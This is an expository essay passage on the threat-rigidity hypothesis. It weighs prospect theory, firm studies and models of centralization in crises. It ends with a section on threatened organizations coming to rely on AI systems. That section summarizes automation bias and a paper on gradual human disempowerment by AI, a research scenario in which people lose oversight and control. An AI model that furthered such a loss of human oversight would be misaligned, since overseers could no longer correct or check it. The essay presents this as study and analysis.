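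Laycock's results therefore weaken any argument that organizations become rigid under threat because their members do, but they don't refute the claim that organizations become rigid. If people under threat often become more responsive, the case for organizational rigidity has to depend on factors such as approval rules, overloaded managers and the difficulty of coordinating a change. Organizations can also change these factors more easily than their employees' reactions to danger.

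People in organizations also worry about what others think of them. One employee in the downsizing company told Amabile and Conti that people "don't take risks because of the ramifications" and feared losing their jobs. Such a person may know what should change and still keep to the usual procedure because they are less likely to be fired for following it. Laycock's final set of studies, which included military personnel, concerned this kind of threat. The results suggested that training in which superiors evaluate people may make them less willing to engage with complex problems, while training meant to help them learn can reduce this risk. The studies measured motivation rather than behavior, but someone who adapts quickly to danger in a virtual world might still be more cautious in front of a boss.

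## When threat produces risk-taking or change instead

Some theories predict that an organization in trouble will become bolder. Its managers may gamble to avoid a loss, or look for changes they would not have considered in a good year. The threat-rigidity hypothesis seems to predict the opposite, and researchers have spent decades trying to work out when each holds.

### The rival predictions

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain how people choose between options with known odds. In the theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as their present position. They tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble that pays slightly more on average, but often gamble to avoid a certain loss. A threat that makes managers expect losses should therefore make them take more risks.

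The behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, makes a similar prediction for a different reason. Managers set a target, or aspiration level, based on the firm's past results and those of similar firms. When results fall short, they search for a remedy, which may lead them to riskier changes.

March and Zur Shapira later proposed that managers can respond to poor results by taking either more risk or less, depending on what they focus on. Audia and Greve (2006) explain in *Less Likely to Fail* that managers who focus on the target see poor results as a gap to close and take more risk as the gap widens, while those who focus on survival see the same results as a step toward failure and take less.

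### A sure loss or a gamble

Suppose Calder Boilers has ordered parts it may not need. It can cancel the order and lose £6 million for certain. Or it can keep the order, with an even chance of losing nothing if sales recover or £12 million if they don't. The average loss is £6 million either way.

In prospect theory, the second 60 hurts less than the first. Researchers often represent this by raising the size of a loss to the power of 0.88 and multiplying by a constant, which is the same for both options here and doesn't affect the comparison:

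cost of the sure loss = 60^0.88 ≈ 36.7

cost of the gamble = 0.5 × 120^0.88 ≈ 33.8

The gamble seems less costly, so the managing director should keep the order. But the difference is only about 8 percent, so a modest reason for caution could outweigh it.

If Calder has 100 in reserves, the sure loss would leave it with 40, while the gamble has an even chance of bankrupting it. A managing director focused on survival would cancel the order. With reserves of 500, the firm would survive either way, and she could concentrate on her target. With reserves of only 50, the sure loss would bankrupt the firm, and the gamble would be her only chance of saving it. A focus on survival therefore favors caution only while a safe option still exists.

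Canceling the order wouldn't show that Calder had become rigid, since a calm director might do the same. It would be a sign of rigidity if, for example, she never thought to ask the supplier for later delivery. Audia and Greve draw the same distinction between managers who can't think of risky options and managers who see them but prefer safety.

### Small and large shipbuilders

Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies showing that below-target performance affected firms' risk-taking. Four suggested that poor performance led to more risk and two that it led to less, contrary to their authors' predictions.

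They thought a firm's size might explain the conflict, because a large firm can survive losses that would ruin a small one. They tested this with 178 firm-years of data on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. Expanding a shipyard is risky because demand for ships fluctuates and the equipment is hard to dispose of. They compared each firm's returns with a target based on its own past results, mostly recent ones, and measured how much it then expanded.

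Small firms invested less as their returns fell further below target, while large firms invested more or showed no clear change. The estimates imply that when return on equity was 10 percentage points below target, the smallest firm, with 538 employees, had about 7 percent less machinery by value than it would otherwise have had, and the largest, with 78,104 employees, had about 31 percent more.

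The firm size at which caution gives way to risk-taking is uncertain. The estimate is about 1,600 employees for machinery and about 6,600 for a broader measure that also includes buildings and staff. The pattern also appeared only when the researchers compared a firm with its own past, and falling short of competitors' results had no significant effect.

The results fit March and Shapira's idea, but Audia and Greve did not observe what managers paid attention to. Small shipbuilders may have wanted to expand but failed to get loans. The researchers controlled for operating cash flow, which makes a simple shortage of money a less likely explanation, but cash flow doesn't measure how willing banks were to lend. They also found that expansion significantly increased the debts of small firms but not large ones. This suggests that small firms had good reason to be careful, so their caution is weaker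 evidence of a psychological reaction to threat.

### When prospect theory also predicts caution

Prospect theory doesn't always predict that a struggling firm will gamble. Bromiley and Rau (2022) argue in *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues* that management researchers have usually applied only part of the theory. Most business risks could bring either a gain or a loss, and for these the theory predicts strong caution, because people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

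For example, suppose Calder could invest in a new production line with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60, an average gain of 20. If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, the possible gain adds about 29 to the project's value and the possible loss subtracts about 37, so the managing director turns it down. Bromiley had earlier calculated that caution about such mixed gambles can be as much as ten times as strong as the appetite for risk when every outcome is a loss.

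The theory also holds that people distort probabilities. They may treat a 50 percent chance as about 40 percent, which would make Calder's gamble on the parts look even better. But they exaggerate very small chances. A director who treats a 1 percent chance of losing 120 as a 2 percent chance would rather pay 1.2 for certain, which is roughly why people buy insurance.

Prospect theory also doesn't specify where the reference point comes from. Kahneman and Tversky imposed it in their experiments, but Calder's directors might measure a new project against last year's profit, the annual budget or zero. The theory also assumes that people judge each choice separately, so a bad year doesn't automatically turn the next investment into a choice between losses. If Calder cuts its investment after a bad year, prospect theory might have predicted the cut. A researcher can't tell without knowing how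 the directors saw the possible outcomes.

Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, suggest another way the theories might agree. If a threat makes the future of the existing business very uncertain, keeping the business unchanged may look like the risky choice, so a manager who wants to take a risk would do nothing new.

In two experiments, each with 150 Americans recruited online, participants read six business scenarios and decided whether a company should innovate. For each participant, three scenarios described a threat and three an opportunity. Participants chose innovation in 65 percent of threat scenarios and 72 percent of opportunity scenarios in the first experiment, and in 58 and 77 percent in the second.

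Neither experiment included neutral scenarios, so threats may have discouraged innovation or opportunities may have encouraged it. The choices were also hypothetical, and most participants probably had little experience making such decisions.

The proposed explanation fits only some of the answers. In the first experiment, participants considered innovation the more uncertain option less often under threat, but still in 66 percent of cases. In those cases, an appetite for risk should have led them to innovate. In the second experiment, participants expected to regret a failed innovation more when the company was under threat. But accounting for regret reduced the estimated effect of threat by only about 3 percent, so regret seems to explain little of that effect.

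### Risky and new are different

Prospect theory concerns how much an option's results might vary, while threat-rigidity concerns how far a response departs from habit, so a response can be both risky and familiar. For example, Calder could borrow heavily to offer builders a 30 percent discount, its usual response but on a scale that might ruin it. It could also try something new at little risk by installing heat pumps in a few houses for one builder.

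The shipyard study is a better test of theories about risk than of threat-rigidity. A large shipbuilder that responds to poor returns by adding a dock is taking a risk, but it may be repeating what it did in the last slump.

In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow followed the whole carburetor industry over twenty years and found a burst of innovative performance as a new technology threatened to replace carburetors. They called this a "last gasp" and argued that it could either give established firms false hope or let them displace the new technology.

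These firms responded actively, which counts against the simplest version of threat-rigidity. But they were still making carburetors, and a firm that puts its best engineers to work on its old product may be innovating within a very rigid strategy. Calder would be in this position if it responded to the ban on gas boilers in new houses by designing its most efficient gas boiler yet.

### Losing resources or losing control

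Several researchers have tried to reconcile the theories by distinguishing two kinds of threat. An organization may expect to lose resources, such as money or customers, or its managers may expect to lose control over events, which researchers call a control-reducing threat.

William Ocasio pointed out in a 1995 article that prospect theory deals with risky options whose odds people know, while threat-rigidity deals with situations where the odds are unknown. Drawing on his article, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (2006) that expecting to lose resources makes managers bolder, while expecting to lose control sends them back to established practices.

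March and Shapira's interviews with managers support the distinction to some extent. The managers thought missing a target justified taking risks. They also thought risks were more justified when they had enough assets to feel in control of the organization's future. Without that sense of control, taking a risk seemed like gambling to them.

Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) tested the distinction in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*. They linked threats that reduced control to internal actions, and likely losses to external ones. At Calder, an internal action might be reorganizing the factory, and an external one might be selling boilers in another country. Threats had the effects the researchers expected from earlier work, but opportunities did not.

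The result suggests that managers who doubt their control over the market turn to what they can still control. Turning inward isn't quite the same as rigidity, because Calder could completely reorganize its factory, while an external action could be as routine as another discount for builders.

The distinction is also hard to apply, because many threats involve both kinds of loss. In the studies that George and colleagues cite, managers' perceptions of the two correlated at .50 to .56, so one would account for only about 25 to 31 percent of the variation in the other. The two perceptions can be measured separately, but they often occur together. When Calder's orders fall, the managing director may worry about running out of cash and also feel that nothing she does will bring the builders back.

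George and colleagues proposed that decision makers who aren't sure which kind of threat they face will combine bold and cautious responses, making one symbolic and the other substantive. Calder might announce a heat-pump division while spending nearly all its money on gas. Organizations do behave this way, but the proposal makes the theory harder to test because bold action, caution and a mixture of the two can all fit it.

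### Small and large losses

The size of the loss might also determine which theory applies. Shimizu (2007), in *Prospect theory, behavioral theory, and the threat-rigidity thesis*, examined whether firms sold or kept units they had acquired. According to De Schryver's *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, Shimizu expected small losses to make individuals take risks and organizations search for solutions, both of which would push a firm toward selling. With large losses, Shimizu expected organizational rigidity to offset the individual appetite for risk.

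Shimizu expected worse performance to make a sale more likely, but expected this effect to weaken as losses grew. Data on publicly traded American firms showed this pattern. Shimizu concluded that no single theory could explain the firms' decisions about whether to sell.

Selling a unit may not be the risky choice, though. A firm that sells a troubled acquisition gives up the chance that the unit will recover, but it also raises cash and returns to the business it knows best. According to the 1981 article's theory, threatened organizations conserve resources, so a sale could be a rigid response. If so, a weaker tendency to sell at large losses would mean less rigidity, the reverse of what Shimizu assumed.

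De Schryver objected that the 1981 article applied to any threat, whether or not it endangered survival. Managers of a secure firm can still feel threatened when it misses a target they badly want to meet. De Schryver also doubted that prospect theory describes managers well, because they rarely have to choose immediately between options with stated odds. They can often wait, learn more and try to persuade colleagues.

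Laycock's experiments with individuals bear on this objection because the participants learned the odds from experience. Threat made them more sensitive to rewards but not to punishments. Laycock concluded that threat had not simply made people more averse to losses, which suggests that results from choices with stated odds may not apply when people have to discover the odds themselves.

Managers in the same firm may also have different targets. Suppose Calder's profit margin falls to 7 percent, when the managing director wants 10 percent and the head of finance would be content with 5. The managing director thinks the shortfall justifies a risk, while the head of finance wants to protect a result that is above his target. De Schryver used March and Shapira's model to show how managers with different targets can form opposite preferences from the same figures. If the margin then fell to 1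 percent, both might focus on survival and agree to be careful.

When a firm's decision-makers disagree, what the firm does depends on how they settle the disagreement. De Schryver associated the behavioral theory of the firm with agreement on a common course, and threat-rigidity with one person imposing a decision. A researcher who recorded only whether Calder took the risk would miss whether the decision was agreed or imposed.

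*Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a meta-analysis of 113 studies, proposes that much of the conflict in this research comes from combining studies that differ in the kind of feedback a firm received, the action it could take and the conditions it faced. This seems likely, since buying a competitor and selling a failing division are both strategic actions but have opposite effects on a firm's cash. Averaging them would reveal little about whether poor results make firms take more risks.

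### Who gets the blame

The 1981 model also predicts looser control when members blame themselves for a threat or expect to lose. A test of this reversal would have to specify which group is being studied. *Threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), a set of notes on the 1981 article, adds that ties between groups weaken under threat while ties within a group grow stronger. Calder's engineers might unite against its sales team, so control could tighten in each department while the firm as a whole became harder to control.

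The groupthink experiment that gave some threatened groups an excuse for failure comes close to testing the effect of blame. The excuse seemed to ease the pressure to protect the group's image, which is hard to reconcile with the 1981 prediction that members who blame an outside cause will press one another to agree. The experiment doesn't refute that prediction, though, because an excuse for a possible failure differs from an explanation of where the threat came from.

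Explanations also seem to affect whether managers change course. Hayward and Shimizu (2006), in *De-commitment to losing strategic action*, compared 68 firms that sold acquisitions with 68 that kept theirs. The results suggest that whether chief executives gave up on a poor acquisition depended partly on how they could account for the failure. The study drew on mental accounting, the idea that people keep separate tallies of gains and losses.

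In a related argument cited by Bromiley and Rau, Mark Mone, William McKinley and Vincent Barker proposed in 1998 that whether decline leads to innovation depends partly on how managers explain it. It matters whether managers see the decline as permanent or temporary, and whether they think they can control its causes. A director who expects the gas market to recover next year, for example, has little reason to redesign her products.

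The point about control fits the replication of Gilbert's work. But these findings and arguments concern what a firm does with its money and businesses, while the 1981 reversal concerns what happens among the members of a group. For example, a chief executive could sell a failed acquisition without anyone else gaining influence.

### Could the evidence count against threat-rigidity?

Researchers use "threat-rigidity" for very different things. *Coping with the Threat?* (2026) treats negative performance feedback as the threat and examines whether it leads supervisors to adopt a "bottom-line mentality", an overriding concern with results such as profit. But such feedback may not threaten anyone's vital interests, and a supervisor who thinks only about profit might pursue it in a new way. In *Creativity during threat to organizational survival*, Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues use the theory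 to study whether employees' creativity helps them keep their jobs during layoffs.

DeBode and colleagues' complaint that researchers have not kept to the theory's assumptions therefore concerns more than terminology. If threat can mean a bad review, a fall in profit or a danger to survival, and rigidity can mean caution, cost-cutting or low creativity, a researcher can find support for the hypothesis almost anywhere. A defender can explain away contrary results just as easily, for instance by saying that large shipbuilders that expanded after poor returns must not have felt threatened.

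Asking managers how much they feared failure would test the argument that the large shipbuilders were not threatened. If managers at large and small firms had been equally afraid and the large firms had still expanded, that argument would fail, and fear of failure could not explain why the two groups behaved differently.

De Schryver thinks no simple test can ever decide between threat-rigidity and the behavioral theory of the firm, partly because researchers can't easily observe restrictions on information. This seems too pessimistic about the separate parts of the hypothesis. The Tycoon simulation tested information and control separately, and Laycock's experiments tested whether threatened individuals fall back on habit. Both produced some results that went against the hypothesis.

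Testing the whole hypothesis would require studying organizations that meet its conditions, where members expect serious harm, blame an outside cause and believe they can overcome the threat. If such organizations usually consulted more sources, shared decisions more widely and tried more unfamiliar responses than before, the 1981 model would be wrong.

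## When central control helps in a crisis and when it harms

A chief executive who takes over decisions in a crisis can stop her departments from working against one another. But she decides later than they would have, and she relies on reports that other people have selected and shortened. Whether central control helps depends on how much harm poor coordination would do and how quickly the facts change.

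### Coordination and delay

Suppose Calder Boilers has regional depots that stock boilers for nearby builders. The depot managers know what builders want today, while headquarters works from reports d days old. Each day, local demand, measured in pallets of boilers, moves up or down by a random amount with mean zero and variance s².

If each day's change is independent of the others, the variances add up, so after d days the average squared gap between actual demand and the report is d × s². Suppose a mismatch between stock and demand costs £1,000 times the square of the number of pallets, so that being wrong by two pallets costs £4,000. Deciding centrally then costs an average of d × s² thousand pounds.

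The depot managers avoid this cost because their information is current. But they act separately, so they order the same scarce stock and undercut each other's prices, which costs c. Headquarters should decide if

d × s² < c

Suppose centralizing delays decisions by three days, and poor coordination causes a loss of 6. In a calm month, with s² = 1, the delay causes a loss of 3, so Calder should centralize. In a turbulent month, with s² = 4, the delay causes a loss of 12, so Calder should leave the decisions to the depots. The better choice changes at s² = 2, where the two losses are equal.

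A crisis can also strengthen the case for central control. If a shortage makes the depots compete for the same boilers, c might rise to 15, and headquarters should then decide even in the turbulent month. Faster reporting also favors central control, because cutting the delay from three days to one reduces the loss from late decisions in the turbulent month to only 4.

However, centralizing can lengthen the delay. If headquarters has to approve every order and falls seven days behind, late decisions cost 7 even in the calm month, and the depots would do better on their own. If the reports to headquarters omit something important and this adds 4 to the cost of central decisions, the calm-month total also rises from 3 to 7. The overload and narrowed information that the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts would therefore make central control less useful just as the organization adopts it.

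Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, derived a more general rule for agents that share a goal, such as linked computer servers. In their model, conditions drift but tend to return to an average, so an old report gradually becomes useless. They measure delay against the coherence time, T. After one coherence time, the best forecast keeps only about 37 percent of the last reading's distance from the average. Fresh local information is better than a complete but older picture when

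delay / T > ½ × ln(1 / (1 − η))

Here η is the loss when each agent knows only its own current conditions, divided by the loss when agents have no information. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of two independent readings. Knowing one of them halves the loss, so η is 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.35T. If T is ten days, the threshold is about 3.5 days, so one reading from today is more useful than both readings from four days ago.

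The threshold rises when the agents' decisions affect one another more. For ten agents who share a resource, the formula gives about 0.30T if the shared cost has the same weight as their individual costs, and about 0.75T if it has four times the weight. With a coherence time of ten days, it would be worth waiting up to about three days for complete information in the first case and about seven and a half in the second.

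This rule assumes that agents who get the wider view give up their fresh local readings. Moeller and Krishnamachari point out that agents who keep their local readings and also receive the older overview can't do worse, because they can ignore whatever doesn't help. Calder could therefore send national figures to its depot managers and let them decide, at least if it trusts them to pursue the firm's interests.

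### When local managers want something else

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, studied firms where that trust might be misplaced. In their model, a plant manager knows which project would earn the most but may prefer another. The chief executive can pay to check early results and, if she has kept control, reverse a bad choice. Turbulence makes this harder, because poor early results may come from a bad choice or from bad luck. The gain from centralizing is

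P × (1 − α) × k − C

where P is the chance that the early results reveal the manager's choice, α is the chance that the manager's favorite project is also the most profitable, k is the profit lost when it isn't, and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose the manager's favorite is the wrong project half the time, a wrong project costs 10, and checking costs 2. If early results reveal the choice 80 percent of the time, centralizing gains 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 2. If turbulence reduces that chance to 20 percent, centralizing loses 1. But a crisis may also widen the conflict of interest, since plant managers tend to resist closures and layoffs. If a wrong project now costs 30, centralizing gains 1 even at 20 percent. Whether a crisis favors central control in this model therefore depends on which effect is larger, and that has to be measured.

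Executives at the chemical company DuPont disagreed about central control during the depression of 1920–21. In the historian Alfred Chandler's account, which Aghion and colleagues retell, one senior manager wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority over the crisis, while another wanted each product department to run its own business. A committee of young managers had proposed decentralizing early in 1920, but senior management had objected. DuPont decentralized in September 1921, after losses on every product except explosives. The threat seems to have helped move the firm toward looser control, the opposite of what the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts.

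### Firms in the Great Recession

Aghion and colleagues used two surveys of manufacturers to find out which effect dominates. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized firms in ten countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. A US Census Bureau survey asked American plants similar questions. The main analyses covered 1,330 firms in the first survey and about 8,800 plants in the second.

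The researchers measured how hard the recession hit each industry by the change in its exports between 2006–07 and 2008–09. They compared firms that had given their plant managers more authority than average before the recession with firms that had given them less.

In industries where exports fell, sales shrank by 8.2 percent a year at the decentralized firms and 11.8 percent at the centralized ones. In the other industries, the two kinds of firm did about equally well. The pattern was almost the same at the American plants, where decentralized plants had an extra advantage of 3.5 percentage points if exports fell in their industry.

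Centralized and decentralized firms had grown at similar rates before the recession. The decentralized firms' advantage appeared in 2008 and lasted roughly five years, so they don't seem to have been better run in general. The international estimates imply that this advantage would disappear in an industry whose exports had grown by more than about 8 percent in total between 2006–07 and 2008–09.

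Productivity also held up better at decentralized firms in hard-hit industries. This does not fit the expectation of some advocates of central control that it helps firms cut costs in a recession, even if they lose some sales. For profits, decentralization had a significant advantage among the American plants but not in the international data. In a 2017 version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues also found that decentralized firms in hard-hit industries were less likely to go bankrupt, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level.

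Turbulence seems to be part of the explanation. Aghion and colleagues measured it by product churn, the number of products a plant added or dropped between two censuses, divided by the average number it made. Decentralized plants did relatively better in industries where churn had increased most. When the researchers allowed for this, the advantage linked to falling exports shrank by a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. But most of the estimate remained, so churn may explain only some of the advantage. A measure based on share-price volatility gave a similar result.

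Authority over new products and sales mattered more than authority over hiring and investment. This fits the idea that decentralization is valuable because of local knowledge, since plant managers are likely to notice early when customers want something different. A firm may therefore do best by centralizing only some decisions. Calder's managing director could take charge of the cash, which every department draws on, and let the depots decide what to stock.

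The firms' structures were not randomly assigned, so the researchers controlled for management quality, firm size and many other characteristics, and also compared plants within the same firm. Decentralization still predicted better results in hard-hit industries. Comparing plants within one firm rules out differences between firms, but headquarters may give the most freedom to the plant managers it trusts most, and those managers might have coped better anyway.

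Aghion and colleagues also roughly estimated that differences in decentralization could account for, on average, about 15 percent of the gap in growth between the US and other countries after the crisis. This figure is not very dependable, because it rises to 32 percent if Sweden is left out. The researchers don't claim that decentralization is always best. Because a recession lasts for years, their results may not apply to a fire or a bank run, in which people have hours to act.

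### Whether hard-hit firms decentralized

Stoker and colleagues, who found a small rise in directive leadership after 2008, cite an earlier version of the research by Aghion and colleagues as evidence that harder-hit organizations decentralized more. The citation is accurate, but the result is a secondary one. In the 2017 version, Aghion's team reported that larger shocks were associated with significantly more decentralization in both surveys, and they reported in the later version that firms facing larger shocks were more likely to decentralize.

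The data for this result are weaker than the data for the sales results. For the international survey, researchers went back to only some of the 2006 firms in 2009 and 2010. In the American survey, managers described 2010 and recalled 2005 on the same form, so the measured change depends on their memories.

The result also compares harder-hit firms with others, so it could appear even if every firm tightened control, provided the hardest-hit firms tightened it least. Even so, it counts against the idea that a greater threat leads to greater centralization, and it fits the finding that directive leadership did not rise more in countries with deeper recessions. A firm can also give its plant managers more say over products while factory-floor supervisors give stricter instructions, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

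### Changing structure during a crisis

The recession study compared firms by the structure they already had. A firm that reorganizes during a crisis may not get the same results as one that has had that structure for years. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* (2011) examined the change in structure itself, using 93 four-person teams in a command-and-control simulation.

Teams found it harder to move from a decentralized structure to a centralized one than the reverse. The teams that centralized became less adaptable, as is usual under central control, but did not gain the usual efficiency. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* warns against predicting the effects of a reorganization from studies of teams that never changed their structure.

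One plausible reason is that people keep their old habits. If Calder's department heads are used to spending their own budgets, they may go on making promises to suppliers after the managing director has taken over purchasing. She then has to approve deals she dislikes or break the promises, and she has had little practice at making so many decisions herself.

This matters for threat-rigidity because the hypothesis is about organizations that tighten control after a threat appears. Central control might work well for a fire brigade that always uses it but badly for a firm that adopts it in an emergency. However, the experiment tested a change of structure rather than a threat, and teams in a simulation have much less shared history than a real organization. The experiment can't show how long the difficulty would last or whether fear would make it worse.

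### When the center overloads

In *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016) modeled how a headquarters can become overloaded by its own mistakes. Headquarters receives orders from above and requests for decisions from the field. As its workload rises, it gets a larger share of its decisions wrong. Each wrong command causes trouble in the field, which returns to headquarters as new requests:

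next workload = new orders + requests from the field

next requests = K × workload × share of decisions that are wrong

The share of wrong decisions follows an S-shaped curve:

share wrong = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^((workload − a) / b))

In these formulas, K is the number of new requests that each wrong command causes, a is the workload at which half the decisions are wrong, and b determines how gradually errors increase. The table shows an invented example with a = 100 and b = 10.

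| New orders per period | New requests per wrong command (K) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | Workload settles at about 63, with 2 percent of decisions wrong |
| 66 | 2 | Workload and errors keep growing |
| 66 | 1 | Workload settles at about 69, with 4 percent of decisions wrong |

With K at 2, a 10 percent increase in orders is enough to cause a collapse with little warning. If headquarters starts with only the 66 new orders, its error rate rises from 3 to 13 percent over the first six rounds of commands and responses, then passes 50 percent two rounds later. In the last row, the orders are the same, but headquarters copes because people in the field can deal with more of the trouble themselves.

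Hubbard and colleagues also simulated a hierarchy with several levels. Its performance stayed nearly constant as orders increased, then fell rapidly. Overload spread because a struggling unit sent more questions to its superior, who then made mistakes that affected other subordinates. At Calder, one confused department could delay decisions for all the others in this way.

Their remedies include discarding excess work, giving lower levels more power to decide, and reducing the need for coordination. Another is command by negation, in which subordinates go ahead with their plans unless a superior objects. Calder's managing director could let her department heads buy what they need. She would stop only the purchases she thinks are wrong, so an unread request would no longer hold up the work. The researchers also tested a broker that moved tasks away from struggling units, which let the organization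 handle more orders before it collapsed.

The model shows how mistakes can lead to more mistakes, but it can't predict when a particular organization would collapse. Hubbard and colleagues based the S-shaped curve on laboratory research and acknowledged that there is little conclusive evidence for such a curve in complex team decisions. The simple version of the model also doesn't allow for real commanders noticing that they are falling behind and handing over some of their work.

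### Incident command

Emergency services have long tried to combine central coordination with local discretion. *Hospital incident command system (HICS) performance in Iran* traces the Incident Command System to a series of wildfires in Southern California in 1970. The system was meant to simplify communication and establish clear lines of authority. It typically has five functions: command, planning, operations, logistics, and finance and administration. Because the structure is standardized, agencies from different jurisdictions can work together within it, and they can adapt it to each incident.

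At a warehouse fire, for example, an incident commander might decide which parts of the building to save and where to send each crew, because coordination matters most for those decisions. But if the roof sags, the leader of a crew at the back can pull her people out without asking first and then report to her superior, since a few minutes' delay could kill someone.

Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied how a fire department used this system. Many managers at the time were trying looser structures, hoping to become more flexible. The fire department offered a different model, in which a formal hierarchy could support reliable work in volatile conditions. But a case study of one department can't show how well it would have done under another system.

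Hospitals adapted the Incident Command System in 1991. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Farcas, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Incident Command System for Disaster Preparedness*, described a hospital-wide command center working alongside a separate "Forward Command" in the emergency department, which gave that department its own command structure within the wider one. The researchers hoped that such planning would reduce communication breakdowns, but they did not compare the hospital's results with those of other hospitals.

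Bahrami, Ardalan and colleagues (2020) reviewed the broader literature in *Factors Affecting the Effectiveness of Hospital Incident Command System*. They included 48 of the 992 articles and documents they identified, and sorted the results into six groups. They asked what affects how well the system functions, not whether hospitals that use it do better than similar hospitals that don't.

A standard structure might also make an organization less flexible. *Emergency incident management*, a study of fire and emergency services, examines how far the existing control system helps or limits flexibility in unpredictable incidents. The World Trade Center simulations described earlier give some reason for concern, because units trained for emergencies adapted more slowly than others when they lost members. Those units may have kept their usual patterns of communication even after losing the people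 who were part of them.

### Moving decisions to the people with expertise

*High Reliability Organizing*, an article on managing wildland fire, describes a high-reliability organization as one that consistently gets the results it intends where errors can be catastrophic. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that research on such organizations began in the mid-1980s, when she started studying them at Berkeley with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick joined them soon afterward.

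One practice associated with these organizations is letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. The hierarchy stays in place for ordinary work. Suppose a Calder boiler leaks carbon monoxide in a customer's house. The most experienced service engineer might decide whether to stop all deliveries, even though the head of sales outranks her. The managing director would still make sure the factory, depots and customers all received the same instructions. Once the engineer had found the fault, the usual lines of authority would apply again.

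This differs from ordinary decentralization, which assigns a decision to a lower level in advance. Moving decisions case by case is more flexible, but people have to agree quickly on who the expert is. It also requires senior people to give way under pressure, and junior people to speak up when they may be most inclined to defer.

*Reexamining threat rigidity* recommends reducing rigid responses to threat through crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and question decisions, and through the principles of high-reliability organizations. It draws on theory and findings from several fields to give reasons to expect these methods to help, but it does not test them directly.

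The low error rates of high-reliability organizations are weak evidence that their practices work, because researchers define these organizations partly by their reliability. An airline might have few accidents because it lets junior staff challenge their superiors, or because it has better equipment or spends more on maintenance. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to find organizations doing similar work, introduce the practice in some of them, and compare error rates.

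The 1981 hypothesis gives another reason to rehearse such arrangements before a crisis. If threatened organizations fall back on what they have practiced most, one that regularly practices handing decisions to the best-informed person may do the same under threat. Kamphuis's experiment with officer cadets offers limited support, since a short training session protected coordination in threatened teams. It didn't test whether practice would make a frightened commander more willing to let someone else decide.

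## Whether a threatened institution would rely on one AI system

When Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed their hypothesis, no manager could ask a computer program to read every report and recommend a decision. A manager who can do so could narrow her information and concentrate control by letting one system replace much of what she used to hear from engineers, advisers and department heads. Whether a threat would push her to do this depends partly on what counts as relying on a system.

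### Consulting, following and handing over authority

The managing director of Calder Boilers might consult an AI system, asking it why orders have fallen and weighing its answer against what her head of sales thinks. She might follow it by default, signing the purchase orders it drafts each week unless something looks wrong. Or she might give it authority to act, letting it place and cancel orders with suppliers on its own.

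Engineers divide automation more finely. Elish (2019) describes a scale with ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. The three kinds of reliance are enough for the threat-rigidity hypothesis. Consulting a system affects what leaders know. Following it by default affects who decides in practice, even though the leaders keep their formal authority. A system with authority to act can take an action before anyone has reviewed it.

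A firm that consults an AI system can start following it without deciding to. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They warn that both organizations and individuals may favor a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. If Calder's managing director has signed two hundred of the system's proposals in a row, she may no longer be reading them. A rule that a person must approve every decision therefore doesn't show how much the firm relies on the system.

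### Why threat might increase reliance

The part of the hypothesis about restricted information implies that a threatened organization will favor an AI system that summarizes everything. When three hundred messages are waiting, the managing director can ask for a one-page summary. If she then stops phoning the trade association because the summary seems to cover what she would learn from the call, she is using fewer sources, even though the system has read more documents than she ever did. The hypothesis predicts that as orders fall she will consult the system more and other people less, a prediction that would be wrong if she consulted both more.

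Under constriction of control, a few leaders make more of the decisions, so they benefit from a tool that lets them act without many subordinates. A managing director who takes over purchasing still needs people to compare prices, check stock and carry out her decisions, and she can easily become overloaded. An AI system could do much of this work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over human work. They add that AI systems appeal to governments that can control them partly because the systems don't build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, as human officials sometimes do. A leader who wants fewer people involved in a crisis has an extra reason to value this.

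But a leader who tightens control wants to replace her subordinates' judgment, not her own. She may give the system the authority her department heads used to have but keep all of her own. Calder's system might then reorder screws without asking anyone, while Calder alone decides whether to close a factory.

Reliance on routines favors AI only where people already used it regularly. A firm whose system has forecast orders for three years will probably turn to it when orders fall, while one that bought the system last month will probably go back to its spreadsheets. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), which discusses how organizations might use AI for decisions with uncertain outcomes, notes that organizations need to decide quickly, so a new tool faces a serious barrier if they can't use it effectively in the time they have.

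AI is already routine in some workplaces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labor. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall during the year, and one team stopped holding them.

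These researchers began asking their colleagues for less help even though they faced no crisis. Someone who compares an organization before and after a threat could therefore mistakenly attribute a shift from colleagues to AI to the threat, when it may have already been happening.

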